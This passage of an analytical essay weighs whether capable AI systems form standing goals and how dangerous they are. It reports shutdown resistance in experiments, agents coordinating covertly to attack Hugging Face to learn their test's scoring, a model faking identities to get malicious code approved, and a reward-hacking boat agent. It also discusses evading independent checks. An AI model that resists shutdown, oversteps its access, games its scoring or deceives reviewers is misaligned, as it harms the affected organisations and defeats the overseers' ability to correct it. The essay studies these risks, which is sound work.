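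Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same set-up in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and attributed the models' behaviour to unclear instructions rather than self-preservation. The models had been told to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, but not which instruction came first. Their written reasoning was mostly about finishing the problems. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated explicitly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied.

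One would expect this result from a model pursuing its assigned task, but not from one with a standing goal of staying switched on, which would have had as much reason to resist after the clarification as before. The model might have hidden such a goal, but nothing in the experiment suggests this, and the simpler explanation accounts for the results.

After the reanalysis, Palisade tested more models and found that some still interfered with shutdown at times despite clear instructions. The wording made a large difference, and models resisted more when told something about their own survival, such as that they would never run again. This could be a weak aim of self-preservation that certain wording brings out, or it could equally be imitation, since human writing is full of characters who fight for their lives. Sonnet 4's shifting answers about disconnection fit imitation better, because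 a settled aim should produce more consistent answers. But Sonnet 4 was only talking, and a different model might behave differently when it can act.

### The 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, during a test of their cyber-security skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

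The agents clearly showed goal-directed behaviour, keeping to an aim despite obstacles. They did so collectively, which no laboratory experiment described here had tested. The shared messages may have helped them keep to the aim, much as a written plan helps a team when its members change. If so, a group of agents could pursue a goal more persistently than any of its members would alone, and tests on single models would not detect this.

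Whether the agents had a standing goal depends on where their interest in the scoring came from. They may have derived it from the task, since knowing how a test is marked can help you do well on it. In that case, the interest would have ended with the test. But a model that had learned to look for the scoring rule in thousands of training tasks might look for it everywhere, which would be much closer to a standing goal. Researchers could test this by giving the agents work that nobody scores, or work where knowing the scoring rule could not help, and checking whether they still look for it. One incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, even with 700 agents, because they read one another's messages and so were not independent observations.

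The incident looks more like the result of mistaken rewards, which Hägele and colleagues warn about, than like the industrial accidents they predict. Such rewards would produce an agent that attends to the score and not to the work. But about 500 agents in the same test did not join in, so whatever influenced the others did not affect all the agents in the same way.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code approved. Fourie treats this deception as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which are unprogrammed subgoals that help achieve the assigned goal. He is more cautious about the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, which he doesn't consider direct evidence. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A model that attacks the wrong target because its test has no proper boundary is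 dangerous, but it is still doing its assigned task and needs no further goal.

### Behaviour, standing goals and desires

More capable models can pursue a goal for longer and through more obstacles, so in that sense goal-directed behaviour has increased with capability. It is much less certain that they pursue goals more single-mindedly, and they may just get further before losing track of the goal. Models from early 2025 often failed to use abilities they had, and on hard questions larger models' errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models.

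The evidence for standing goals is thinner. Good evidence would be an aim that appeared across unrelated tasks, survived changes of wording, and led the model to sacrifice some success at its assigned task. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found partly meet the first condition, but nobody has shown that models sacrifice task success for them. Resistance to shutdown does not survive changes of wording. The interest in scoring might meet all three conditions, and it seems the most promising place to look because training gives a clear reason for it to exist. Researchers may not find a stored description of the goal, however. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work on mice whose brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal was. A model could similarly have a lasting habit of working towards a high score without representing high scores as something to want.

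None of these experiments tests whether AI systems have mental states, such as desires, that cause their actions. Fourie recounts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between a standard view of agency, which requires such states, and a non-standard view, on which agency comes in degrees and requires only that a system interact with its surroundings, act autonomously and adapt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have a high degree of agency on the non-standard view. On the standard view, they would be agents only if their internal states count as desires, and Searle could accept every result reported here and still deny that they do.

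## What each answer implies for the danger of advanced AI

The danger of advanced AI depends partly on whether machines can exceed human intelligence and whether they would then have thoughts or goals of their own. Each of the four main combinations of answers leaves some danger.

| If this is true | It rules out | This danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can be more intelligent than a human | Machines that can outthink every person | Large numbers of human-level systems, misuse and faulty design |
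| Only a being with original intentionality can be | Superhuman intelligence in a machine without a mind | Whatever mindless machines can do, and real malice in a machine that has a mind |
| Machines can be, and high ability brings goals | Very little | Systems that pursue goals against people's interests and resist correction |
| Machines can be, without goals of their own | Machines that turn against people on their own account | Misuse, wrong answers that people trust, and goals that people add later |

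### Danger without superhuman intelligence

People of ordinary human intelligence have built nuclear weapons and overthrown governments, so machines could do great harm without being more intelligent than people. Bales and colleagues point out that the usual argument for catastrophic risk doesn't need a unified notion of general intelligence. It only requires systems that are very good at tasks that bring power, such as spreading false information, making money on the stock market or developing weapons.

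AI systems can also make up in numbers for what they lack in individual brilliance, which Bales and colleagues call "supernumerosity". Software is easy to copy, and a million copies of a system as able as an average office worker, running day and night, would do as much work in a week as 4.2 million people working forty hours each. Copies that cooperated might gain power that none could gain alone. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, was a small example of such cooperation.

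Copies of one model also share its faults. In a company with a million employees, some will refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. A million copies have all had the same training, so a message that persuades one of them to break the law may well persuade the rest. But a developer who finds a fault can correct it in every copy at once.

People would be safer in some ways if nothing could exceed human intelligence. No intelligence explosion could leave them behind, and investigators could hope to understand any plan that AI systems made. But investigators would have to discover the plan in time, and systems that ran a thousand times faster than people could carry out much of it before anyone had finished reading it.

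### Searle's argument against a machine uprising

Searle's 2014 review of *Superintelligence* argues that machines will not rise up against us, however capable they become. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. To rise up against people, machines would need a real motive for harming them.
2. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
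4. So computers will not rise up against people.

Searle supports the third step with the Chinese room argument. On the second step, Hibbard quotes him as saying that if we fear a malicious superintelligence, its malice has to be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." Searle even denied that Deep Blue literally played chess against Kasparov, because it was not conscious of the game or anything else.

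Many philosophers would dispute the second and third steps, but even if both are true, the argument fails at the first. Searle accepted that unconscious computers can fly aircraft and drive cars. He also found it easy to imagine a conscious programmer making robots that kill every human they recognise. So he allowed that a mindless machine can act to bring about people's deaths, and denied only that it could do so from desires of its own.

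A machine can also end up with a target that nobody chose, and this doesn't require a will to rebel. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose developers wanted it to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer in circles, collecting the same points repeatedly instead of winning the race.

In the same review, Searle wrote that anyone trying to build an artificial brain should care about the inner processes and not the external behaviour. Hibbard disagrees because he thinks the danger of AI is in its behaviour. Searle's advice is good for someone who wants to create a mind but poor for someone who wants to avoid being hit by a self-driving car, and Hibbard notes that Google worked hard on the safety of its cars. He also warns of machines that change the people whose approval they are supposed to earn, which requires no malice either.

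*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them. That person would want to know which moves Deep Blue tends to make and how well it plays, not whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player. MIRI adds that Searle ignored a note in which Bostrom wrote that "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his book's concerns.

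MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose main worry is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective. If the objective covers only some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extremes. For example, a program whose only objective is to minimise a van's delivery time will drive the van as fast as it can go, regardless of the risk to pedestrians.

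Chalmers had given much the same answer four years before the review, as his practical reason for measuring intelligence by outputs. The mathematician Olle Häggström argued on the Oxford University Press blog that Searle's conclusion about an uprising doesn't hold even if one accepts the Chinese room argument. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed in the same article, agrees with Searle that computers can't think. But he wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the pressing problem is what our surroundings are gradually enabling computers to achieve.

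Searle could reply that a mindless machine that kills people is malfunctioning rather than rising up, and this may fit ordinary usage. However, a cracked bridge doesn't react to the engineers repairing it. A system that steers towards an outcome may treat repairs as an obstacle, just as a chess program responds to an opponent's good move. Anyone who prepared only for ordinary malfunctions would be unprepared for this.

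### Malice and responsibility

If Searle is right that machines have no motives, they can't hate people, take revenge or enjoy cruelty. Such a machine wouldn't go out of its way to hurt someone, as a malicious enemy may. It would do harm only as a side effect or when the harm helped it reach its target. Changing the target or making the harm useless would remove the reason for it. But an indifferent machine can still be deadly. MIRI compares such systems to invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction without hating them.

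People also remain responsible for what computers do. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives the usual philosophical conditions for holding someone responsible for an action. The person must have known, or been in a position to know, the relevant facts, and been able to respond to reasons for and against the action, including moral ones. On Searle's view, a computer knows nothing and responds to no reasons, so it meets neither condition, but its developers and owners often meet both.

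In 2012, faulty code in the trading programs of Knight Capital, an American firm, made millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. Responsibility lay with people rather than the programs, so the sensible questions were who had tested the programs and who could have stopped them sooner. Developers of more advanced systems may say that they could not have foreseen a particular action, but that excuse is weaker if they knew their system was unpredictable and released it anyway.

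Searle's reassurance would not apply to every machine, since he allowed that some artificial systems could think. If superhuman performance required original intentionality, any machine that achieved it would have thoughts of its own, and perhaps desires, so it could actually be malicious. MIRI argues that learning that an AI was conscious would not obviously change our predictions of how it would affect people, though we would then have to consider its welfare. We can, for example, predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious.

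### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

If high ability does come with goals, the danger depends on what those goals are. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, so a highly intelligent system could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

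The orthogonality thesis is not alarming by itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI quotes, also thinks that being smart is different from wanting something, and he concludes that intelligent machines need not want to dominate anyone. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes some writers for arguing that hostile goals are possible and then writing as if they had shown that such goals are likely.

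Omohundro and Bostrom developed the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain instrumental goals. Bales and colleagues note that a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. It will also prove fewer theorems if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. So it has a reason to acquire resources, to survive and to protect its goal, and a system whose goal was to make paperclips would have the same reasons. Pinker's point therefore doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because dominating people might still be useful to a machine that has no desire to do it.

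In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources and survival would help an agent achieve most goals, and that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The second doesn't follow automatically from the first. Driving through red lights would get most people to work sooner, but few do it regularly, because they also care about their safety and driving licences.

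Even the listed subgoals can conflict. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself if it could not control the goals of the improved version. An AI could also want power without wanting to destroy everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but don't usually destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

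### Whether an intelligent system would correct its goals

Müller and Cannon accept that superintelligent AI could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). But they argue that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses, so together they don't show that AI threatens human existence. Escaping control takes general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to think about goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

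They support this with a dilemma. A chess program that considers only the 64 squares is no threat to anyone. To become a threat, it has to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a program could think this far beyond the board but not ask whether winning at chess is worth killing people for.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies that a system whose goal is to make paperclips could have ethical thoughts but would have no reason to act on them. It would judge any other goal by its present standard, the number of paperclips. Switching to the preservation of ecosystems would usually produce fewer, so it would keep its goal. It would switch if doing so led to more paperclips, for instance if a more powerful AI promised to maintain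 a mountain of them in return.

This also explains why the line between the two kinds of thoughts is not arbitrary. Thinking about the power supply helps the system win in a way that thinking about the wrongness of killing doesn't. Bales and colleagues add that some people have threatened large parts of humanity without ever reconsidering their aims, even though people have general intelligence.

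Häggström's argument could still fail if there are objective moral truths, but he points out that any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover those truths, and that knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each a 50% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all are true at 12.5%. Even if all three were true, the true morality might not favour us. If it required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might convert human beings into some material that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

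Another objection is that the system might not protect its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to take the means to its ends, since it no longer has that end. This seems right about an agent whose goal simply fades. It is less convincing about an agent that plans ahead, because that agent chooses while it still has the goal and can foresee that a later change would leave fewer paperclips.

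Häggström is more convincing than Müller and Cannon about a system with one definite final goal, but their doubts have more force if real systems don't have such a goal. People seldom know exactly what their final goals are, which is partly why they can persuade one another to change them. Häggström regards this uncertainty as a kind of confusion that a superintelligence would lack. But a trained model might share it, because nobody writes a single final goal into the model and training may leave a mixture of tendencies.

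### When agents would seek power

Tarsney tested instrumental convergence mathematically by asking what one can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events, and its strategy determines the probability of each final outcome. It always maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a random process that favours no outcome in advance and never leaves the agent indifferent between all of them. Tarsney measures the agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about.

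Tarsney proves that an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second would and something more. If the first option extends the range of what the agent can do in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and it usually has other possibilities as well.

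Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and here the theory often makes no prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and gives the other three equal chances. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, and leaves each of the others with a sixth. The expected utilities depend on how easily the agent is pleased:

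| Agent | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 | A |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |

The first agent wants the power to avoid a disaster, and the second wants the power to achieve one rare success. Tarsney uses examples like this to prove that no ranking of all possible situations by power can reliably predict which situations such agents will prefer.

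The gap matters less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. Such control would help with almost every goal, so the agent may be willing to take large risks to get it. In a world with many strong rivals, where pursuing power takes a lot of effort and resources and rarely succeeds completely, we may be able to infer very little from instrumental convergence. The danger therefore depends on a system's opportunities as well as its goals, so people have a reason to limit those opportunities even when they can't find out what the goals are.

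One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any suggestion. Each of them has complete power over the toppings, and this takes no power from the others. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also considers an agent with random desires, but reaches a more reassuring result. The odds are somewhat better than even that the agent will leave less to luck, prevent its desires from changing and keep more choices open. Gallow finds no better than even odds that it will promote its own survival, improve its own mind or gather resources.

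Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree about survival because they make different assumptions. Gallow lets the agent have desires about its own existence, as a person may wish never to have been born. The agent may then care whether it is dead or idle, and with random desires it is as likely to prefer one as the other. Tarsney treats death and idleness as having the same result. That seems closer to the truth for a system that cares only about theorems or paperclips, since it would mind being dead only because it could then produce no more of them.

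Neither model describes how AI systems will get their goals. Developers will choose the training, and they will presumably try to produce systems that avoid seizing power. Bales and colleagues credit Ben Goertzel with the point that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which may not be typical of all possible goals. Treating goals as random is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about them, but a developer who knows something about a system's training has some information about its likely goals.

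### Many values instead of one

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence applies to language models. These models learn human values from the same text as human knowledge, and he thinks the two can't be separated. A model asked to design a highly productive paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

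He also thinks that an agent with a single overriding goal could never be intelligent enough to be dangerous. It would face the frame problem: it could not examine everything that might be relevant. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, and the possibilities in the real world are unlimited. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to think about termites, rust and sunspots as well as people. Living things cope because they have many values, which direct their attention to things that matter, such as food or danger, and hold each other in check.

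The first argument is a good reason to doubt that the paperclip story describes models trained mainly on text, but it is less reliable for models that developers have also rewarded for results. The model that invented false identities to get malicious code approved did so even though it had presumably been trained on a great deal of text that condemns fraud.

The argument from the frame problem would also rule out strong chess programs, which already exist. They beat every human player by concentrating on promising moves instead of examining 10^88 sequences. An agent that wanted power would likewise need only good guesses about which obstacles matter most, as a human dictator does. Heylighen could answer that such guesses depend on values, but an agent can judge what is relevant to its goal without having good values, as a burglar does when choosing a window.

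Heylighen accepts that a system might do wrong while pursuing a goal its user gave it. For example, it might try to save the user's job by looking for material to blackmail their boss. He expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails, meaning training that makes a model refuse. He admits that people can sometimes get around them, but expects guardrails to become more reliable. His view therefore implies that AI may do serious harm while serving a user, but will not try to conquer the world for its own reasons.

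### Superhuman systems without goals

A superhuman system with no goals of its own, such as the proposed Scientist AI, would have no reason to resist being switched off. The main danger would come from the people who use it. Heylighen mentions users who ask for help making a bomb, writing a blackmail note or breaking into a computer, and a more capable system could give them better help. Searle similarly holds, according to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, that computers threaten us only when people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Refusing harmful requests is only a partial solution, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus.

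People may also trust wrong answers. Suppose a medical system is right 99.9% of the time and doctors are right 95%. Patients would be better off if doctors followed its advice. But if it answered a million questions a day, it would still give a thousand wrong answers, and doctors who had stopped checking would be less likely to notice them. The mistakes would also be more alike. A thousand doctors working alone make different mistakes, but if they all consult one system, they may all prescribe the same harmful drug on the same day. Where the system's ability is superhuman, people may be unable to tell that an answer is wrong.

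Somebody could also give the system a goal later, by connecting it to a program that acts on its answers. If a thousand organisations had a copy, and each independently had a 1% chance per year of giving it a dangerous goal in this way, the chance that at least one would do so within a year is more than 99.99%. This figure is only an illustration, because real organisations don't act independently, but it shows why a safe design would not be enough without control over who can get copies. The danger would not depend on instrumental convergence if people deliberately gave AI systems power-seeking goals, as Bales and colleagues note they might.

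Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument but have a similar worry. They think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

### Accidents and plans

How consistently a system behaves also affects what kind of harm to expect. If advanced systems make inconsistent errors on hard tasks, as Hägele and colleagues found with current models, the harm will more often resemble Knight Capital's losses than a campaign to seize power. Such a campaign might need hundreds of steps over several months, and a system that kept losing track of its aim would probably not finish it. An accident may need only one bad step. If an agent destroyed important data once in 100,000 tasks, and its copies together performed ten million tasks a day, it would happen a hundred times a day.

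Accidents and deliberate plans require different precautions. If two independent checks each miss 10% of random errors, together they miss only 1%. But a system pursuing a forbidden outcome would look for actions that both checks miss, so the 1% figure would no longer apply. Backups, spending limits and gradual release work well against random errors, but if a system had a plan, people would also have to consider how it might respond to each precaution.

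Inconsistency also makes a system harder to test. If a system has a fixed wrong aim and does not hide it, a single well-chosen test may reveal it. A system that fails at random 3% of the time has almost a 5% chance of passing a hundred tests. Its owners might then use it for something where even one failure is unacceptable.
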